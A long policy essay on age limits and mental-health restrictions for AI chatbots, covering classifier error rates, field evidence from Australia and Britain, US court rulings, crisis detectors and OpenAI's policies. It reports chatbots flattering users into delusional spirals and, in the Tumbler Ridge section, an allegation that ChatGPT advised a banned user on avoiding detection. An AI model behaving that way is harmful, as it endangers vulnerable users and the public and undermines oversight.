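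A company could meet the 15 per cent limit by raising the cut-off above 18. In the bell-curve example, it would need to require an estimated age of about 21 and a half to stop all but 15 per cent of those aged 17 and a half. That cut-off would also stop about three quarters of 19-year-olds and nearly a fifth of 25-year-olds, who would have to prove their age another way. A better algorithm would stop fewer adults, but with any algorithm, letting fewer under-18s through means stopping more adults.

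Error rates also differ between groups. NIST found that errors were almost always larger for women's faces, and that accuracy varied with where people were born. EFF makes the stronger claim that the tools consistently fail for Black and Asian people. The NYC Health Department (2025), which broadly supported New York's draft rules, was also worried about large differences by sex, ethnicity and image quality. An average can hide these differences, since a method that passed 5 per cent of 17-year-olds in one half of the population and 25 per cent in the other would average 15 per cent.

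California's proposal would require a method that is reasonably effective and testable, and a public report on how the company determines age. It sets no such numbers, which leaves room for new technology but means a company can't be sure in advance that its method is accurate enough.

New York's rules set no maximum for the opposite error, adults wrongly classed as minors. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* warns that companies will therefore prefer methods that turn away too many adults. The rules do require companies to offer an appeal and to measure this error during annual certification, but the certification reports do not have to be public. If every method is inconclusive and the company does not otherwise know that the user is a minor, it may presume the user is an adult.

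The institute also points out that testing methods one at a time does not show how well they work together. Suppose two methods each wrongly pass 8 per cent of 16-year-olds, the legal maximum, and a user who fails one may try the other. If their errors are independent, the share who pass at least one is 1 − 0.92², or about 15 per cent. Each method would comply, but together they would let through nearly twice as many 16-year-olds as either alone.

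### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI began introducing age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. Its model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active and how usage changes over time. If the model estimates that the user is under 18, or the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT switches to a version with less graphic violence, no sexual or romantic role-play and tighter limits on material about self-harm and extreme dieting. This is a safer default because the user keeps the account and most of its features.

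An adult mistakenly given the restricted version can appeal in the settings by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Most adults never have to send either, but OpenAI has to analyse everyone's behaviour to avoid asking them for proof of age.

OpenAI launched the system without publishing an accuracy figure. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that the system had at one point misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. ZwillGen's account of New York's rules suggests that using platform activity to infer age can count as age inference, so a system like this could qualify if it passed certification. With that error rate, it could have met New York's limits only if well over half of the minors were 17.

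### Moving the cut-off

A chatbot might have 100 million users, of whom 10 million are minors. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults would find 9 million minors, miss 1 million and flag 4.5 million adults. Adults would make up a third of the 13.5 million people flagged, despite the low error rate, because they outnumber minors nine to one.

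The company can change these numbers without improving the classifier, by raising or lowering the score at which it restricts a user's account. The table assumes that the classifier's scores for minors and adults follow bell curves of equal width.

| Share of minors caught | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 million | 1.7 million | 17% |
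| 90% | 1 million | 4.5 million | 33% |
| 95% | 500,000 | 9 million | 49% |
| 99% | 100,000 | 24.7 million | 71% |

Each further step flags more adults for every extra minor caught. Going from 90 to 95 per cent catches 500,000 more minors and flags 4.5 million more adults, or nine adults per extra minor. Going from 95 to 99 per cent flags about 39 adults per extra minor.

If the minors were spread evenly over the ages 13 to 17, New York's limits would allow a method to miss at most 560,000 of them. The 90 per cent setting would fail and the 95 per cent setting might pass, depending on which minors it missed. The company would then have given 9 million adults the restricted version. If 80 per cent of them appealed successfully, 1.8 million would still have it.

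The share of flagged people who are adults depends on the mix of users as well as the classifier. On a service for office workers with 2 million minors among its 100 million users, the original setting would flag 1.8 million minors and 4.9 million adults, so nearly three quarters of the people flagged would be adults.

The right cut-off also depends on what happens to the people above it. If they only lose romantic role-play until they send a selfie, a company could reasonably choose the 95 per cent setting. Under a rule like the GUARD Act's ban on companions, the same setting would shut out 9 million adults until they proved their age, and the 500,000 missed minors would get the full adult version.

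## Whether age limits work in practice

An age check's error rate covers only people who go through the check, so it leaves out a teenager who borrows a brother's account and a company that never runs the check. An age limit works in practice if it meets three conditions: fewer minors reach the restricted service, those kept out do not move to something worse, and harm to minors falls. Most field studies measure the first, some measure part of the second, and almost none yet provide evidence on the third. The American chatbot laws have not taken effect, so the best evidence comes from age limits on social media and pornography.

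### Do fewer minors get in?

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Platforms can be fined, but children and parents cannot. By mid-December the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, and one child can have several accounts, some of them long abandoned, so the total is a poor measure of how many children left.

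eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), from the Australian online safety regulator, is more informative. It surveyed the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, shortly before the rule began and about three months later.

| | Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 1 | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 1 | 85.9% | 81.5% |
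| Used messaging services at least daily | 2 | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online games every day | 2 | 26.4% | 29.0% |

About 13 per cent of the children had an account before the rule but none afterwards. Roughly three quarters of that group still used a restricted platform, for example by watching YouTube without logging in.

Half of the children who still had an account said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Some 37 per cent had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and 18 per cent said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7 per cent mentioned a virtual private network (VPN), since few children needed one. The results from the first three months therefore mostly show what happens when platforms do very little age checking.

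Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents over the same period. They compared those just under 16 with those just over, who should be similar except that the law covers only the younger group. A jump in use at the sixteenth birthday would be evidence that the law works. They found no clear jump, but the test was very weak because only 87 participants were close enough to 16 for the main comparison. The estimated difference in daily use was about 5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that ran from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other, wide enough to include almost any effect.

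The simpler figures give more reason to suspect that the law had an effect. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those aged 16 and over. If daily use would have risen as much in the younger group without the law, the law could have reduced it by as much as 18 points. But the older group had only 100 members, and its rise may be chance. More than 85 per cent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Depending on age, 9 to 29 per cent had used someone else's account, 15 to 19 per cent a fake one, and only 2 to 3 per cent a VPN or similar tool.

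Since July 2025, Britain has required services that allow pornography or material promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders to use "highly effective" age checks, which rules out relying on a typed birth date. The British communications regulator Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counted 69 million completed checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months.

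Ofcom also tracked the devices of a panel of children aged 8 to 14 between October 2025 and March 2026. In a month, 8 per cent opened a pornography site, and half of those reached only sites with age checks. About 87 per cent of the visits lasted under 30 seconds, which suggests that many children met a check and gave up on that site. This is better evidence than a survey because it does not depend on children admitting what they did. But the tracking could not show what was on the screen, and the panel left out 15- to 17-year-olds, who are probably the most determined. The before-and-after comparison also rests on only the five children who visited pornography sites in both phases of the research. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight after it introduced checks.

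### Where they go instead

More than half of the 257 services that children in Ofcom's panel visited had no age check. One 14-year-old boy visited only Pornhub in the first phase and 25 pornography services in the second. Ofcom estimates that people in Britain visit about 20,000 pornography services, far more than a regulator can pursue one by one. Search engines make the unchecked ones easy to find. In May 2026, a third of Google's first-page results for general pornography searches led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British users. The number of top-100 sites with checks has fallen since January as unchecked sites have become more popular, so companies that obey the law are losing visitors and advertising revenue to those that ignore it.

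American evidence is similar. Louisiana's age-check law for pornography took effect in January 2023, and 25 states had such laws in force by January 2026, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) compared Google searches in states with and without these laws. Searches for the largest compliant site fell by 51 per cent, while searches for the largest non-compliant site rose by 48 per cent and searches for VPNs by 24 per cent. This is good evidence that users move between sites but poor evidence about children, because Google's figures do not separate adults from minors and much of the change may be adults avoiding an identity check.

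*Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a government-commissioned BMG Research survey of 2,299 British children aged 11 to 17, found that 39 per cent had got round an age check and 53 per cent had chosen a site, app or game to avoid one. Ofcom describes circumvention as low, but both findings can be right because the survey also counted tick boxes and typed birth dates as age checks. Among children who had pretended to be older, 45 per cent gave a false date of birth and only 11 per cent used a parent's or relative's identity document. About 10 per cent of all children surveyed had changed their apparent location to get past a check. Half of those who had got round a check said they then came across harmful content.

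In Australia, the movement was milder. The rise in messaging may mean only that friends kept talking somewhere else, and without a comparison group, eSafety could not separate the law's effect from the change of season or from children growing older. More worryingly, among parents whose children used social media, the share who did not know about it rose from 23 to 33 per cent. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used chatbots, and among the adolescents studied by Barnes and colleagues, more reported spending less time with AI companions than reported spending more. But most had never had to leave social media, so they had little reason to look for a replacement.

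### Whether harm falls

Australian children reported little or no change in wellbeing after three months of the restrictions, and 65 per cent thought the restrictions had not affected them. In a survey by the Molly Rose Foundation, reported in The Independent's *The huge number of under-16s still using social media in Australia* (2026), over half said the ban had made no difference to their safety online. Since social media use had barely fallen, these results cannot show whether an effective ban would help.

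Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that reviews of the research have found only small associations between social media use and adolescent mental health. This suggests that the average benefit of an age limit will be modest, though a few vulnerable children could still benefit a lot. The same team's *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* describes a four-wave study that will follow young Australians' mental health under the law. For pornography, the British figures measure exposure, and nobody has yet shown how much harm the age checks prevented.

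### What carries over to chatbots

The clearest lesson for chatbots is that a duty to take reasonable steps achieves little if a company can satisfy it, or thinks it can, without asking most users anything. Ofcom's findings also cast doubt on inferring age from behaviour, the method OpenAI chose for ChatGPT. Some of the social media services most popular with children use this method, and Ofcom has "serious doubts" about some of their systems, which may have missed large numbers of children. A chatbot company has more evidence to draw on, since a long conversation about school can reveal a great deal about someone's age, but the method still needs to be tested.

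Limits on chatbots will probably affect movement to other services differently than age checks on pornography sites do. A chatbot that refuses romantic role-play can still help a child with homework, whereas a pornography site that blocks a child offers nothing else. The feature limits in New York and California should therefore drive away fewer minors than the GUARD Act's outright ban on companions. But minors who want the forbidden feature can switch within minutes to a foreign companion app with no age check, and they don't lose contact with friends by switching, as they would by leaving Instagram.

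Logged-out use should weaken New York's law less than it did Australia's. The Australian rule applies to accounts, so a child can still watch videos without one. In New York, an anonymous visitor should get the restricted version because the company has not checked their age.

### Character.AI

The closest thing to a field test of age limits on chatbots is Character.AI's removal of open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. The company announced the change on 29 October, limited minors to two hours of open-ended chat a day, and then cut the limit to zero by 25 November. To find minors who had given a false birth date, it used its own age-inference model along with outside tools, including Persona. Fewer than 10 per cent of its roughly 20 million monthly users, or up to two million people, had said they were under 18, but that excludes minors who had lied about their age.

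There is little public evidence of how many minors got past the checks or what the rest did instead. Some presumably moved to rival companion apps or general-purpose chatbots, and some may have stopped using chatbots. The episode shows that a company can withdraw a feature from a whole age group in a month, but not whether those teenagers ended up safer.

Character.AI's bankruptcy raises a different problem, because a bankrupt company's user data can be among the assets for sale. The company, which had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million,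 subject to court approval. When Character.AI announced the result, it promised that the service would keep running and that user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

That promise depends on the accuracy of the company's age records. If the system classified a 15-year-old as an adult, the buyer will get that child's conversations too. It may also get the conversations a user had with a character at 16 if that user has since turned 18, depending on how the company applies the exception. Withholding data from a buyer also doesn't delete it. A law that restricts the sale of children's data should therefore specify what happens to the data when the company fails, including data from users who were minors when they shared it.

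### The costs to everyone else

In 2025 hackers breached a company that handled customer support for the chat service Discord and exposed images of government identity documents. Discord said about 70,000 users were affected. Many had sent their documents to appeal a decision about their age, as adults will do when a chatbot wrongly restricts them. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) lists this breach alongside the 2024 compromise of an age-verification company and a leak from Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they have dated. New York's requirement that companies delete age data immediately would limit the damage from such a breach, but outsiders can rarely confirm that a company has deleted the data.

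The same researchers examined age checks on adult websites in four European countries and found that cheap, widely available tricks could defeat many of them. This makes the tradeoff worse for adults, who give up some privacy even though a determined teenager can still get in.

Losing anonymity can also deter lawful use. Someone who wants to ask a chatbot about an abortion or an abusive partner may decide not to if they must first show a passport. But an age check need not reveal a name. Facial age estimation accounted for 68 per cent of completed checks on the pornography services Ofcom analysed. France requires pornography sites to offer at least one method under which no single party can link a person's identity to the site they visit. Such a method would protect chatbot users less, because a chatbot account often includes an email address, a payment card and months of personal conversation.

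Age checks are hardest on adults who look young and have no current identity document. Offering several ways to prove age helps, and the British pornography services Ofcom studied offered three on average.

### Age checks in American courts

In the most important ruling, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Supreme Court upheld, 6–3, a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the court had applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to use the least restrictive means available, and kept a similar federal law on hold because filtering software on home computers seemed less restrictive. In *Paxton* it applied intermediate scrutiny, which a law can pass if it serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The majority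 reasoned that minors have no right to see such material and that the burden on adults was incidental.

Most of what a chatbot writes is unlike that material. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, because a state may not invent new categories of speech to keep from children. A rule against sexual role-play with minors is close to the law upheld in *Paxton*, but New York's ban on offering a 15-year-old a personal opinion is closer to the one struck down in *Brown*. A general-purpose chatbot also resembles a bookshop more than a pornography site. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked a Texas law requiring app stores to check users' ages, comparing it to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door, and Texas appealed.

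States could argue that a chatbot's output is not speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeals court is unlikely to rule on that question in this case.

Courts have been reluctant to rule on social media age checks before they take effect. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law while the case continued, though Justice Kavanaugh thought the law was probably unconstitutional. The next month a federal appeals court found it too early to judge the age checks in California's social media law because the state had not finished its rules. No court appears to have ruled yet on the New York or California chatbot law. A company that challenges either law will have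 a better chance against the limits on ordinary conversation than against those on sexual content.

### Leaving it to parents

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) argues that legislators are copying social media policies that already work badly. Ambrose opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors and legal time limits, and proposes instead that Congress require operating systems to offer a "child flag" that parents can switch on. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content when it is on. Parents would also get better controls over privacy, content and time spent.

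This plan would not require adults to prove anything and would create no new store of documents. It would also let families set their own rules, so a parent could allow a 16-year-old to practise French with a chatbot for three hours. But the flag is optional, unlike the age prompt on every device under California's device law. The flag therefore protects only children whose parents know about it and use it, and the children most at risk from a chatbot may be those with the least attentive parents. In Australia, a third of parents whose children used social media were unaware of it. Among Australian children who kept a social media account, 11 per cent said a parent had helped them get round the restriction.

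Supporters of legal limits reply that a family acting alone cannot change what other families do. After the Australian rule began, the share of children who agreed that most people their age use social media fell from 85 to 74 per cent, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. Australia's government compares the rule to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. Many teenagers drink despite the age limit, but few people think shops should therefore sell them alcohol. Amrit Kaur Purba, in a commentary quoted by Psychiatric News, blames weak implementation and writes that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one".

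The peer pressure argument is weaker for chatbots, because a child without an AI companion is not left out of a group of friends. That makes safer defaults like California's more attractive. They protect children even when their parents do nothing, provided the company knows or assumes the user is a child.

None of these rules works well when the model runs on the user's own computer, because no provider is there to check the user's age or notice a crisis. Open models that fit on a home graphics card are already good enough for companionship. A teenager could download one from a foreign website and run it with free software, even if the state regulated companies that sell companion apps and app stores refused downloads to devices registered to children. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that enforcing age checks already tempts governments to ban VPNs and restrict open-source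 operating systems. Trying to keep minors away from local models would increase that temptation and place a heavy burden on everyone who uses such software lawfully.

Few teenagers probably run AI models on their own computers to avoid age checks for now. Very few young Australians used a VPN while a fake birth date worked, and setting up a local model usually takes more effort. More teenagers will have a reason to try as checks on hosted services get stricter. Parents can stop a child from installing software on a family computer, but a teenager who owns the computer and knows how to run a model can probably remove the controls too.

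## Limiting access on grounds of mental health

Mental health is harder to verify than age because it can change, and many people who fall seriously ill have no earlier diagnosis. No document can prove that someone will not have a manic episode next month. A rule that restricts access to chatbots on these grounds therefore has to rely on medical records, on what people write, or on users' own judgement of their risk.

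### Four kinds of restriction

| Restriction | Trigger | What the user loses | Adopted or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion by diagnosis | A medical record or a declaration | The whole service | No prominent example among general-purpose chatbots |
| Restriction based on writing | Threats or signs of a crisis | Some features, or the account | OpenAI bans users who plan violence |
| Changed responses | Signs of distress or delusion | Little, since the conversation continues | OpenAI; New York and California require crisis referrals from companion chatbots |
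| Limits that users set | The user's own choice | Whatever the user chose | OpenAI lets adults name a contact for it to alert, which is a safeguard but not a limit |

The state laws mostly regulate how AI services respond to users. Since November 2025, New York has required companies that run AI companions to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. California's S.B. 243 has imposed a similar duty since January 2026. An Illinois law of August 2025 forbids companies to offer therapy by AI to anyone. *DelusionEval* (2026) reports that 42 US states have demanded that AI companies guard against flattery and "delusional outputs".

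Excluding people by diagnosis would require every user to disclose medical information, including the great majority who have no relevant diagnosis. It would also miss people at the start of an illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who came to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot while doctors treated him for psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions. Before his first psychotic episode, his only psychiatric history was social anxiety, treated by a school counsellor.

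### Harm and benefit

The largest search for harm comes from Denmark. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, psychiatrists there screened the health records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness and found several cases in which chatbots seemed to have worsened delusions, and possibly mania, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Futurism reports that 181 notes mentioned chatbots and that dozens of patients appeared to have worsened. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, called this "the tip of the iceberg" in NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*, because a case appears in the records only if staff wrote it down. He also thought growing awareness among staff explained part of the increase in such notes over time. The study therefore shows that the problem exists but does not measure how common it is.

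Case reports have the same weakness. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) collected 35 cases in which psychotic symptoms began or worsened while someone was using a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, another review, concludes that such evidence cannot establish that the chatbot was the cause. People who are becoming psychotic often withdraw from others and sleep badly, so long nights with a chatbot may be a result of the illness as well as a cause.

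The evidence about what the chatbots do is better. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real conversations from people who said a chatbot had harmed them. The chatbots flattered these users heavily, and many responded badly to people in crisis. Common themes included a belief that the chatbot was conscious and a romantic attachment to it. *DelusionEval* then turned transcripts from 18 such users into 677 test conversations, gave them to current models and checked for 16 kinds of behaviour linked to delusions. In August 2026 the models still showed such behaviour.

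Making a chatbot truthful would only partly protect users from delusions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates beliefs by the rules of probability while talking to a chatbot that tends to agree. Forcing the chatbot to state only facts made delusions less likely but did not eliminate them, because it could still choose facts that supported the user's view. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a neighbour is spying on them, and the chatbot mentions ten true facts that each seem twice as likely if the suspicion is right. If the person wrongly treats those facts as a fair sample, the odds double ten times, from 1:99 to about 10:1, and they end up 91 per cent sure.

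Chatbots can also help. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use it for four weeks or to wait. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent, more than in the waiting group. But the trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and staff supervised the conversations, so its results are weak evidence about whether an ordinary chatbot is good for the people whom a restriction would target.

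Only a small share of ChatGPT users show signs of serious mental distress, but they are a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups overlap. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new rates. If the 2025 rates still held, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.35 million would show explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent.

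These rates depend on a detection system. If it wrongly flagged 0.07 per cent of healthy users, the measured rate would be 0.07 per cent even if nobody was ill. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement could change the figures significantly.

### Why most flags would be wrong

When a condition is rare, even an accurate detector will mostly flag people who don't have it. The share of flags that are right is:

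(*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the share of users who have the condition, *s* is the share of those users the detector correctly flags, and *f* is the share of all other users it wrongly flags.

If a service has 1 billion weekly users and 0.07 per cent of them, or 700,000, show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 90 per cent of these users finds 630,000. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999.3 million, it adds about 10 million people without these signs, and only about 6 per cent of its flags are right. If it wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent, it adds about 1 million, and 39 per cent of its flags are right. The age classifier in the earlier example wrongly flagged 5 per cent of adults, yet two thirds of its flags were right because minors made up a tenth of its users.

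Published detectors come close to these assumptions in some tests and fall far short in others. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared a filter from the health technology company Verily, where most of the researchers work, with general safety filters from OpenAI and NVIDIA. The tests used 1,800 simulated messages, half of them about a crisis, and 794 messages from an NVIDIA collection. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. The last column of the table applies each detector's error rates to a population in which 0.07 per cent are ill.

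| Detector and test | Cases caught | Others wrongly flagged | Share of flags right at 0.07% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verily, simulated messages | 99.0% | 0.8% | 8% |
| Verily, NVIDIA collection | 98.2% | 14.1% | 0.5% |
| OpenAI, simulated messages | 41.9% | 0.1% | 23% |
| OpenAI, NVIDIA collection | 88.2% | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| NVIDIA, simulated messages | 75.9% | 24.4% | 0.2% |
| Slingshot AI, real conversations | 100% | 0.8% | 8% |

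OpenAI's filter has the best final figure because it rarely flagged harmless simulated messages, but it missed more than half of the crises. Verily's filter missed almost none, but its rate of wrong flags rose from under 1 per cent to 14 per cent on unfamiliar data. A company that chose a filter based on the first test could find that it performs much worse on other data.

The Slingshot AI test is the most realistic but very small. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The detector flagged all six and five others, so 55 per cent of its flags were right. With so few cases, the true share of such conversations it catches could be as low as 54 per cent. The detector also did well partly because 1 per cent of conversations in a mental-health app involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, far above 0.07 per cent.

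*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) cites earlier studies in which language models detected suicidal thoughts and signs of psychosis with 82 to 89 per cent accuracy. A detector that was right about 89 per cent of healthy users would still wrongly flag 110 million out of a billion healthy users.

Tests on single messages or conversations also understate how many people a filter will wrongly flag, because each person sends many messages. Mother Jones (2026) reports that ChatGPT has over 800 million users and receives 2.5 billion queries a day. If those are weekly users, each sends about 22 queries a week on average. At that rate, a filter that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless messages would flag about 2 per cent of healthy users every week, if its errors were independent.

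Any filter will miss some people in crisis. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user who had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and the strength of the urge. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety filter did not react. AI companies also often cannot monitor business accounts. A threat assessor who had seen half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots told Mother Jones that most of them were about possible workplace violence.

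### What should follow a flag

Even a weak signal can justify a response that does little harm to people flagged by mistake. If ChatGPT showed a crisis line's number to all 10.6 million people flagged in the first example, 10 million would see a message they didn't need. Suspending everyone flagged would deprive those 10 million of a tool they may rely on at work. Nelson and colleagues conclude that false alarms rule out using such filters fully automatically, but whether they do depends on what the filter triggers.

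The mildest step is to change how the model responds. In October 2025 OpenAI trained its default model to avoid affirming delusions and to point distressed users toward other people, and it began sending sensitive conversations to safer models. On a set of deliberately hard conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 92 per cent of the new model's answers met OpenAI's standards, up from 27 per cent, but the company graded them with its own automated system. When clinicians judged answers, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

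A pause could interrupt a conversation that is reinforcing a delusion. OpenAI has added reminders to take a break during long sessions, and a law could require the chatbot to stop after several hours. A forced stop makes sense for someone who has spent all night on a theory about secret messages, but not for someone who has just mentioned suicide and may have nobody else to talk to. A chatbot should not end that conversation before offering a way to reach a person.

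Human review can filter out many mistakes, but it is expensive. If each of the 10.6 million flags took five minutes to read, the company would need about 22,000 full-time reviewers. If the rate of wrong flags were 0.1 per cent, it would still need about 3,400. A company with fewer reviewers has to send them only the most alarming cases, so the filter will miss more people.

In May 2026, OpenAI began letting adult ChatGPT users name another adult as a trusted contact, who has a week to accept. If the system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then read the exchange, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that says self-harm has come up but includes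 none of the chat.

This is a good design because the user consented in advance and keeps the account, and a mistaken alert leads only to a worried phone call from a friend. But it covers self-harm and not psychosis or mania, where a friend might notice the change before the user does. It also does nothing for people who have nobody to name as a contact.

Suspending users or notifying the police is much harder to justify for illness alone. OpenAI reserves these measures mainly for danger to others. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), reviewers examine the context of automatically flagged cases and can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer it for deeper investigation. Users can appeal a ban. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. In an August 2025 policy quoted by Mother Jones, OpenAI said it was not referring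 self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. CP24 (2026) reports that the victims were her mother, her 11-year-old half-brother, a teacher's aide and five pupils aged 12 and 13. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 without telling the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the ban.

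The steps OpenAI describes had largely worked up to that point. An automated system found the account, and human reviewers examined it. According to Mother Jones, staff debated whether to contact the police about gun violence scenarios she had described. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning".

The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system to detect banned users who returned, but the company learned of her second account only after the police had released her name. In September, another Mother Jones article alleged that she had continued to discuss attacks through the second account and that ChatGPT had advised her on how to avoid detection. The Canadian Press (2026) notes that the article does not describe its sources and that OpenAI did not immediately respond. A threat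 assessor with decades of experience had already told Mother Jones that people often get around bans on various platforms and carry on.

Banning someone from a free chatbot does little to limit their access, because they can open a new account or switch to a rival service within minutes. It also stops the company from seeing what the person it was worried about is doing. A source in Canadian law enforcement thought OpenAI had acted to limit its own risk. When someone may be planning violence, it may be better to restrict the account while trained reviewers investigate, provided the model reliably refuses to help with an attack. If the September allegations are right, ChatGPT did not reliably refuse.

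Nobody can say whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. *Canada mass shooting suspect had mental health issues* (Hairsine, 2026) reports that officers had visited the suspect's home several times because of her mental health and had taken her to hospital under the province's Mental Health Act. They had also seized guns from the home, which the family later got back. According to Mother Jones, these guns were not used in the attack. A report from OpenAI might have led to a new assessment, or it might have been filed with the earlier warnings without further action.

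OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will consider a referral. O'Leary wrote that it would now report the account it had banned. But almost any lower threshold would look right judged by this case alone. O'Leary did not say how many other accounts OpenAI would report to the police under the new criteria, and some will belong to people who write crime fiction or say violent things they don't mean. Michael German, a former FBI agent, warned in Mother Jones that monitoring of this kind "produces lots of false alarms" and that police have often mishandled the reports they received.

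David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national minimum threshold for reporting, rather than letting each company set its own. Geist (2026) would first require companies to disclose their standards and publish how many reports they make to the police each year. Starting with disclosure seems right, because a legislature would be guessing where to set the threshold if it didn't know how many people it would affect.

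Outsiders still know little about the case. The province's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for its policies and details of its interactions with Van Rootselaar, and in September ordered the company to produce them. The Canadian Press reported in October that OpenAI had challenged the order in court. Several victims and families have sued the company. The news agency reported in September that the provincial government was also suing, but in October said only that the province was pursuing legal options.

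### What gambling and gun laws can teach

Gambling companies have long let customers ban themselves. In Britain, a person who registers with the national scheme Gamstop loses access to every licensed online gambling site for six months, a year or five years, and cannot cancel early. Licensed companies have had to take part since 2020.

Self-exclusion schemes help some people, but many others keep gambling. *Analysis of a Casino's Self-Exclusion Program* (Ladouceur et al., 2000) surveyed people who had banned themselves from a casino in Quebec. Among those who had done so before, 30 per cent had stopped gambling altogether during the earlier ban, but 36 per cent had gone back to the casino and half had gambled on other games. The study had no comparison group, and people who ban themselves are already trying to stop, so the scheme may not account for all of the 30 per cent who stopped.

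The most useful feature to copy is the delay before a limit can be loosened. Someone with bipolar disorder who has had a manic episode could, while well, tell a chatbot to refuse conversations after midnight, keep no memory between sessions and never discuss a particular belief. Loosening these limits would take a week. Without the delay, the user could remove them just when they were needed, as ChatGPT users can remove their trusted contact at any time. These limits need no detector or diagnosis, and they restrict only people who asked for them. Many people in a first episode will not have set any, because they did not know they were at risk.

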